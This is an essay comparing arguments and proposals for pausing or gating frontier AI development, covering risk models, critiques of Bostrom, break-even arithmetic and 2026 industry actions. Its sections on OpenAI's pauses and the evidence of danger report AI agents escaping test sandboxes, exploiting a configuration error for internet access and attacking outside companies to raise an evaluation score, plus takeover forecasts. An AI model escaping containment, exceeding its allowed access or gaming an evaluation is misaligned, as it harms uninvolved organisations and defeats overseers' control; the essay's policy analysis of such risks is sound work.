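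Starting a pause early can work at least as well as starting it late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models the 18 months after AI becomes able to do all software engineering, using estimates from a forecasting group. If development continues at full speed, the modelled chance that humans irreversibly lose control is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts this to 15%, and starting the pause later does not lower it further. Pausing early means that the safety research protects people from every later AI system and that the system running during the pause is less dangerous.

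In Gan's model, waiting to pause is clearly better only if stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge stops being useful. The best pause then starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it looks, because even Gan's earliest pause begins when AI is already very capable. Both results depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. If that research achieves nothing, a pause in Gan's model only prolongs people's exposure to the existing system.

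Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse a necessary one later. Development could move to less careful countries or, if the rules exempted national security, into military programmes. Enforcement could require a powerful surveillance state. Bostrom also shares Barnett's fears that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability, or never end at all.

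Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a rival catches up, though that may also make it very short. An international ban could last longer and leave fewer places for reckless development, but it would be harder to lift. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

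### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) addresses a similar question about wealth. It considers AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption per person. The AI is worth using if this multiple is below the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly extinction risk, and in this example that ratio is ten.

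The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion from the economics of waiting. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all. Jones says the two risk figures are made up, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to them.

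Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk more than greater wealth does. In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite wealth. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Additional money is worth less to people as they get richer, but a longer life and a lower chance of extinction are both gains in survival.

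Giving more weight to future generations can also raise the highest acceptable risk. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, Jones finds that this limit falls towards zero as that weight increases. But if AI halves the death rate, the limit rises above 90% in one example, since all those generations would live longer too. The model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it doesn't show that haste is better than delay. Someone who cares about the distant future would lose very little by adopting AI a decade later at a lower risk, and Jones acknowledges that delay or spending on safety might be better than either option.

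*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover such choices. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the new results include cases where some pause is best.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. By usual estimates of the value of a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. So putting a high value on the lives AI might save is no reason to neglect safety.

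### What Bostrom's critics say he leaves out

Bostrom's paper counts only people who already exist. It shocked the mathematician Olle Häggström, because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to persuade people that future generations matter enormously. Bostrom openly acknowledges the restriction, leaves the view that includes future people for later work, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless advice that policymakers may still follow.

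Bostrom said in reply to similar complaints online that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Working out what a single moral view implies is normal in philosophy, and the paper's title mentions existing people. The criticism is fairer when applied to the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan, which are easy to quote without the caveat.

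The results are also sensitive to a small change in the moral view. One online critic proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the nine-year example, they could then wait about 22 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. The nine-year figure therefore doesn't apply to people who care even modestly about their descendants.

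Another critic pointed out that the simple model gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Few people would accept the second launch, though it is arguably better than the first because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the 97% limit concerns life expectancy and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. Jones admits that his own model treats the two kinds of risk alike and that many people would want stricter limits on extinction.

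Some critics object that people might live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary anti-ageing research, narrower AI systems, or the preservation of their brains until medicine improves. Bostrom considers a sharp fall in the death rate before launch, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. If medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200 without superintelligence, the best wait in the nine-year example would be about 37 years, and the risk at launch would be below 8%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer delay, but notes that progress on ageing has been slow.

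Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Häggström admits that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, a guess that surveys could check. Requiring consent would not help voters work out which date is best for them, but it would stop developers from gambling on everyone's behalf because a formula favours it.

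### Barnett on the utilitarian case for delay

People who want to delay AI often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. Matthew Barnett claims that this argument is not strictly utilitarian. AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave none. A strict utilitarian cares about well-being whoever has it, so they would need a reason to think that the AI civilisation would contain less of it than a human one. Without such a reason, Barnett thinks, the argument relies on a preference for the human species.

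Barnett accepts that utilitarians could supply such a reason, for instance that the AIs would not be conscious, but says they seldom do. The claim is logically correct, but the missing reason is easy to supply. Suppose an AI civilisation were equally likely to be as valuable as a human one or to be worth nothing. Its expected value would be half that of the human future, and losing the other half would still be an astronomical loss. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation might equally be more valuable than ours. The argument then depends on how likely each possibility is, which nobody knows.

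Barnett, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, adds that the longtermist case for a delay requires it to change the distant future permanently. If AI would eventually take over regardless, postponing it by a few years makes almost no difference over millions of years. This is a good reply to someone who only wants to postpone the danger, but not to someone who expects the extra time to make the AI safe.

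### A break-even figure for one year

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If superintelligence would have ended all deaths at once, a one-year delay costs those 62 million lives. On lives alone, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points, since a 0.76% chance of killing everyone also amounts to 62 million expected deaths. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by only 0.076 points. In general, the required reduction is

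sD / N,

where s is the share of deaths AI would prevent, D is the number of deaths in a year, and N is the number of people alive.

A slow roll-out doesn't reduce this loss by itself. Suppose new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, with a tenth of the benefit arriving each year. A one-year delay would then add a tenth of a year's deaths in each of ten years, for the same total of 62 million. The loss would be smaller if other medical advances prevented some of these deaths in the meantime.

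Counting years of life instead of lives can also lower the required reduction. If AI gave each of the 62 million people who would die during the delay only another ten years, while extinction would take 40 years from everyone, the required reduction would be 0.19 percentage points. If successful AI gave everybody 1,400 years, the required reduction would stay at about 0.76 points, because a person who died during the delay would lose roughly as much as one who died in the extinction.

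Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Counting only lives, both judgments fit the arithmetic if AI would end all deaths, because a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.6 points to be worthwhile. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.76 points would be enough, and the ten-year delay he rejects would be worthwhile. Barnett also thinks that the risk is very low and that a delay would hardly reduce it. If AI would end all deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by 0.76 points, which is impossible if the risk is below 0.76% to begin with.

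At the other extreme, the best 12-month pause in Gan's scenario cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, nearly 80 times the stricter break-even figure. The catastrophe in that scenario is a loss of human control, which might not kill everyone, and the starting risk is unusually high. But a cut of 1.2 points in the risk of extinction, a fiftieth of Gan's reduction, would still exceed the break-even figure.

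Counting future people lowers the break-even figure because extinction would also prevent their lives, while a year's delay would not. If F future people count as much as people alive today, the required reduction becomes sD / (N + F).

| Future people counted | Reduction needed if AI would end all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points | 0.076 points |
| 74 billion | 0.076 points | 0.0076 points |
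| 1 trillion | 0.006 points | 0.0006 points |
| 10²³ | 0.00000000000006 points | 0.000000000000006 points |

The last row uses a figure Barnett takes from Bostrom's earlier work on how many people could live if humanity spread through space. At that scale, the problem of tiny probabilities returns. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation would have half the value of a human one should halve F, which hardly changes the lower rows. F becomes irrelevant only if they expect the AI civilisation to be at least as valuable as the human one.

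No matter how many future people are counted, a delay must also reduce the risk from AI enough to offset any other extinction risk that superintelligence would have removed. If engineered pandemics and similar threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would have eliminated it, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by a further 0.1 percentage points. In the lower rows of the table, these 0.1 points make up nearly all of the required reduction. Someone who gives great weight to future generations therefore has to ask whether a year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by more than another year of exposure to the other threats would add.

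## Applying the tests to proposals to pause or gate frontier AI

Few real proposals are as simple as a one-year delay with a known effect on the risk. Some have no end date, some last only days, and some restrict a single use of a model.

### The terms of the proposals

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Every important developer was to take part in a way outsiders could verify, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no laboratory paused.

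In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no date and does not ask anyone to stop building models that fall short of superintelligence.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter global ban. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so they would put all large collections of AI chips under international supervision, and they suggest setting the limit at eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research that makes AI training more efficient, and would use force against a country that built a forbidden data centre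 and ignored all warnings.

The July 2026 staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for much less. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from the leading laboratories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

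Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. AI companies would admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November he added five principles for legislation, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to mandatory testing, and admit the outside evaluators. The government could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

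The remaining principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule would not stop the company from selling the new model in the meantime.

OpenAI has proposed a similar gate, described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

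Others want a full stop, including Lifland and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until security and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) are much better.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

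OpenAI has paused more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing it. In September, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it dealt with the security gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

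OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful but may make it more likely to do things nobody authorised. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by then, and that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends requiring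 by law.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the delayed training run can use whatever the researchers discover in the meantime.

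Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay could lose Anthropic a good part of its lead over OpenAI with one model, while hardly changing when somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay therefore does very little to pace AI, and is better judged by the security work done during it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just reached a natural gap between training runs. An evaluator inside the company could find out, though outsiders can't.

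### The evidence that AI is dangerous

The clearest evidence is the attack by OpenAI's agents. On July 21, 2026, the company disclosed that the agents had broken out of an isolated test system, got onto the internet and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities.

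The reduced safeguards make the incident weaker evidence about the models that customers use. It is still good evidence that isolation can fail, and developers have to test models with reduced safeguards to learn how dangerous the models are. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments, according to EconoTimes.

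The models are also becoming more capable of doing damage. In September, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Progress has probably sped up as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. After seeing the estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers entirely at some point in 2027,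 unless companies deliberately slow down. Before it, the most bullish of them gave an even chance of this happening before 2029. These forecasts moved a long way after one uncertain measurement, so they could move back.

### The sceptical case

The most careful sceptical argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, a capable model has little power until somebody gives it access to important systems, and audits, monitoring and limited permissions can restrict what it does with that access. They would rather make society resilient to failures than restrict who may build models, partly because restriction concentrates power in a few companies. They also think estimates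 of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

The July attack counts against part of this argument, because nobody at Hugging Face had given the agents access to anything. Slow adoption elsewhere also offers little protection if AI speeds up research inside the laboratories, which adopt their own tools almost immediately. But the case for resilience now looks stronger. OpenAI itself is asking governments to help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, and that help would be useful whether or not anyone paused.

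The economist Robin Hanson argued against the 2023 moratorium in "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?". Hanson wrote that for an AI to take over, one system would have to improve suddenly and far beyond its rivals, without its owners noticing or stopping it, and its goals would have to turn against them. Most technologies have instead improved in many small steps at many companies. Hanson also suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear that our descendants will be different from us. That suspicion is almost exactly the accusation of status quo bias, and it has little bearing on whether an AI system would obey its operators.

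David Sacks argued in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off had failed, because the leading models were all reaching similar levels instead of one leaving the rest behind. The companies are still close together, which supports Sacks and Hanson against stories about a single runaway system. It's less reassuring if every company trains its models in similar ways, since the models could then share the same faults. METR's estimate also undermines the claim that AI was not speeding up its own development, which was easier to defend in 2025. (Sacks's other charge, regulatory capture, concerns who benefits from the rules rather than whether AI is dangerous.)

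The sceptics' best remaining point is about scale. Nobody was hurt in July, and the economic damage was minimal. Predicting a catastrophe from this requires forecasts about much stronger systems with the same faults and about how badly the defences against them will perform. Someone can accept all the evidence from 2026 and still think the chance of extinction is below 1%.

### The results

The table applies the six tests to a ban on superintelligence, a one-year halt to training models more capable than today's, a gate like the ones Amodei and OpenAI propose, and continuing at the present pace under the companies' own rules. The one-year halt is a composite, since most people now calling for a pause want it to last until some condition is met.

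| Test | Ban | One-year pause | Gate | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Partly passes: the harm is clear, but the conditions for lifting the ban are vague | Passes if it defines "more capable" | Partly passes: the wait has a length, but the capability thresholds are missing | Fails unless supporters say what evidence would make them slow down |
| Reverse it | Passes: supporters do not claim that today's level is best | Passes as a temporary measure, because today's models are better tested than the next ones | Partly passes: 60 to 90 days needs a better justification | Fails for anyone who rejects both a faster and a slower pace without a reason |
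| Weigh both errors | Depends on the risk being high | Depends on the risk and on whether rivals join | Passes over a wide range of estimates if the checks work | Depends on the risk being very low |
| Ask what waiting buys | Fails as a plan for learning, because it has no programme or deadline | Passes if somebody funds the safety research | Partly passes: the proposed wait buys about four months | Partly passes: people learn from use, but possibly too late |
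| Compare with history | Mixed: like mirror bacteria, but with much more to lose | Mixed: like recombinant DNA if the question is narrow, leaded petrol if not | Fairly good: drug approval works, but can be slow | Poor where warnings are already specific, as with asbestos |
| Examine who decides | Risk of institutional conservatism | Lower risk if the pause expires automatically | Depends on who sets and checks the conditions | Companies keep the profits and bear only part of the harm |

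### Vague conditions and unexplained numbers

The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence are sensible in principle, and one of them, public buy-in, is close to the consent that Häggström thinks Bostrom ignores. But a supporter and an opponent could disagree about whether the same survey of scientists showed a broad consensus. Naming a method in advance, such as a two-thirds vote of a particular scientific body, would make a claim of consensus much easier to test. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips is far more precise, but inspectors could enforce it perfectly and still not know whether the ban was necessary.

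The ban does well on the reversal test because its supporters are not defending the status quo. Those who signed the Statement would allow better models than today's, and Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid training that companies now do routinely.

Amodei's waiting period is harder to justify by this test. He evidently thinks that some wait is needed and that a halt would be too long, but there should be a reason for the length he prefers in between. If safety testing took 75 days, for instance, a 60-day wait would be too short and a 120-day wait needlessly long. Anthropic's 14 days look even more arbitrary, although the company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

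If METR is right, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so people who want to continue at the present pace have to say which pace they mean.

OpenAI's September pause does unusually well on these tests for a pause of its size. It followed a specific event, was meant to close a known security gap, and ended after 11 days. It resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium more than the leaded petrol inquiry, because the engineers could answer their question in the time available. However, it dealt with only one route out of the sandbox and did not show that the models had stopped searching for others.

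### How much time the gate would buy

Amodei's November proposal would not provide the extra year or two that he hoped for in September. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

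Lifland's own figures are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty ranges.

By a rough extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's results, each new model would have to wait at least six months to gain a full year. Amodei could reply that he has four other principles, and that blocking models with poor safeguards might add more delay than the wait does. How much delay blocking adds depends on how often models fail. The waiting time may also be unusually productive, because Anthropic lets its safety researchers use a new model during the 14 days when capability researchers can't.

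The conditions themselves are a more serious difficulty. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It also admits that nobody can yet make this documentation as rigorous for AI as for aviation. An agency applying the rule today would have to either accept weak evidence or reject every model, and rejecting every model would amount to a pause.

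Lifland therefore prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But a cap slows safe and dangerous research alike, so it will cause more needless restriction than a good gate would. It seems a better choice than a gate only until the safety tests improve.

### Who would set the conditions

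Under Amodei's plan, the agency could increase the waiting period substantially, but he does not mention a power to shorten it. Without one, officials who fear blame could lengthen the wait after every accident but could not shorten it after good news. Letting the agency shorten the wait when a model passes its tests, and making any increase expire after a year, would correct this without weakening the rule.

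For now, companies set their own conditions. Legislation has largely stalled in the United States. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to change only when Democrats take control of Congress in January, with President Trump still likely to resist. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, a law that took two years to pass would come after the period it was meant to slow. Voluntary measures are therefore worth having even if they are weak. But Anthropic adopted 14 days while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90, which shows how much a company may weaken a rule when it has competitors.

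Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both conditions. Amodei's support for continued liability is useful evidence that he doesn't want regulation mainly to protect his own company, since a company with that motive would probably ask for immunity in return.

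### The rivalry objection

The most common practical objection to a pause, which Amodei shares, is that it gives the lead to whoever does not pause. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A one-year pause in the United States alone could use up the whole lead, and a four-month delay could use up a third to two thirds of it.

These figures assume that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed, which may be too pessimistic. They have learned partly by distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one), so delaying the better model would also delay what they learn from it. A lead can also be lost through theft, so time spent protecting a model's weights, one of the main purposes of Anthropic's delay, could preserve more of the lead than it gives up.

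Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes for illustration that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet for the careful company, because it lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%.

The same numbers can support stopping if others might follow. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95% (an invented figure). A company then does better by stopping first than by continuing if the chance that its rivals join is above 57%. Below that, it should offer to stop if the others do, which gains the benefit of a joint slowdown without the risk of stopping alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a similar idea with OpenAI's staff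 in September, that of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

Lifland's plan to pause first and negotiate afterwards is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, as slowly as they could without losing. This limits the possible loss to the months of negotiation, so the plan is a better bet than an unconditional pause. But it relies on American leaders recognising quickly that the talks have failed, when they will have strong reasons to hope otherwise.

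Any agreement also needs verification. Large training runs use so many chips and so much electricity that a country would have trouble hiding one from satellites and chipmakers. Amodei's waiting period is much harder to check, because only people inside a laboratory can see whether its researchers are using the new model. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They could work well in San Francisco, but China is unlikely to admit them soon. The gate is therefore harder than a pause to turn into a treaty, although it is easier for American companies to accept.

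A training halt also gets harder to verify over time. As researchers find more efficient methods, training a forbidden model takes fewer chips, and eventually they fit in a building too small to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares would ban the research itself for this reason, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A one-year pause mostly avoids the problem, because a year's improvement would probably not make large training runs easy to hide.

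China and the United States have so far agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes it, but it falls far short of letting the two countries inspect each other's data centres. Anyone who opposes a pause only because of China should support serious attempts at such inspections, and if they oppose those too, rivalry with China is not their main reason.

### Disputed probabilities and repairable designs

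Whether someone should support a long ban depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Counting only existing people, a twenty-year ban has to lower the chance of extinction by about 15 percentage points to break even if AI would have ended all deaths, and by 1.5 points if it would have prevented a tenth of them. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% therefore has to reject the ban in both cases, while someone who puts it at 25% can support it in both if it removes most of the risk. Giving great weight to future generations could resolve their disagreement, but clearer wording would not.

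The gate's four-month delay is justified if it lowers the risk of doom by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a smaller reduction may be enough. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% could both support the gate if they expected it to remove a quarter of the risk. Whether it would do so depends on how good the tests are, who runs them and whether other countries adopt similar rules. People can improve all of these without settling the probability of doom. Only someone who thinks the risk is a small fraction of 1%, or that the gate would do nothing, has a reason to reject even a well-designed version.

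Whether the one-year pause is justified depends on both its design and the size of the danger. The design determines whether rivals join and whether anyone does the research, but even a perfectly designed pause is a mistake if the danger is small enough.

Continuing at the present pace is right if the risk is very low or if no available measure would reduce it. Its supporters could greatly strengthen their case by naming a condition for slowing down. For example, they might say they would accept a pause if an agent escaped again and seriously damaged a hospital or a power grid, though by then a pause could be too late to prevent worse harm.

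Amodei and Lifland both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about how long dealing with it would take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could make a great difference. Lifland expects it to take many years, and therefore thinks the United States can't do it without China. Neither has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk. The first few months of any pause would provide some evidence if researchers agreed beforehand which faults they expected to fix, then counted how many they had fixed.
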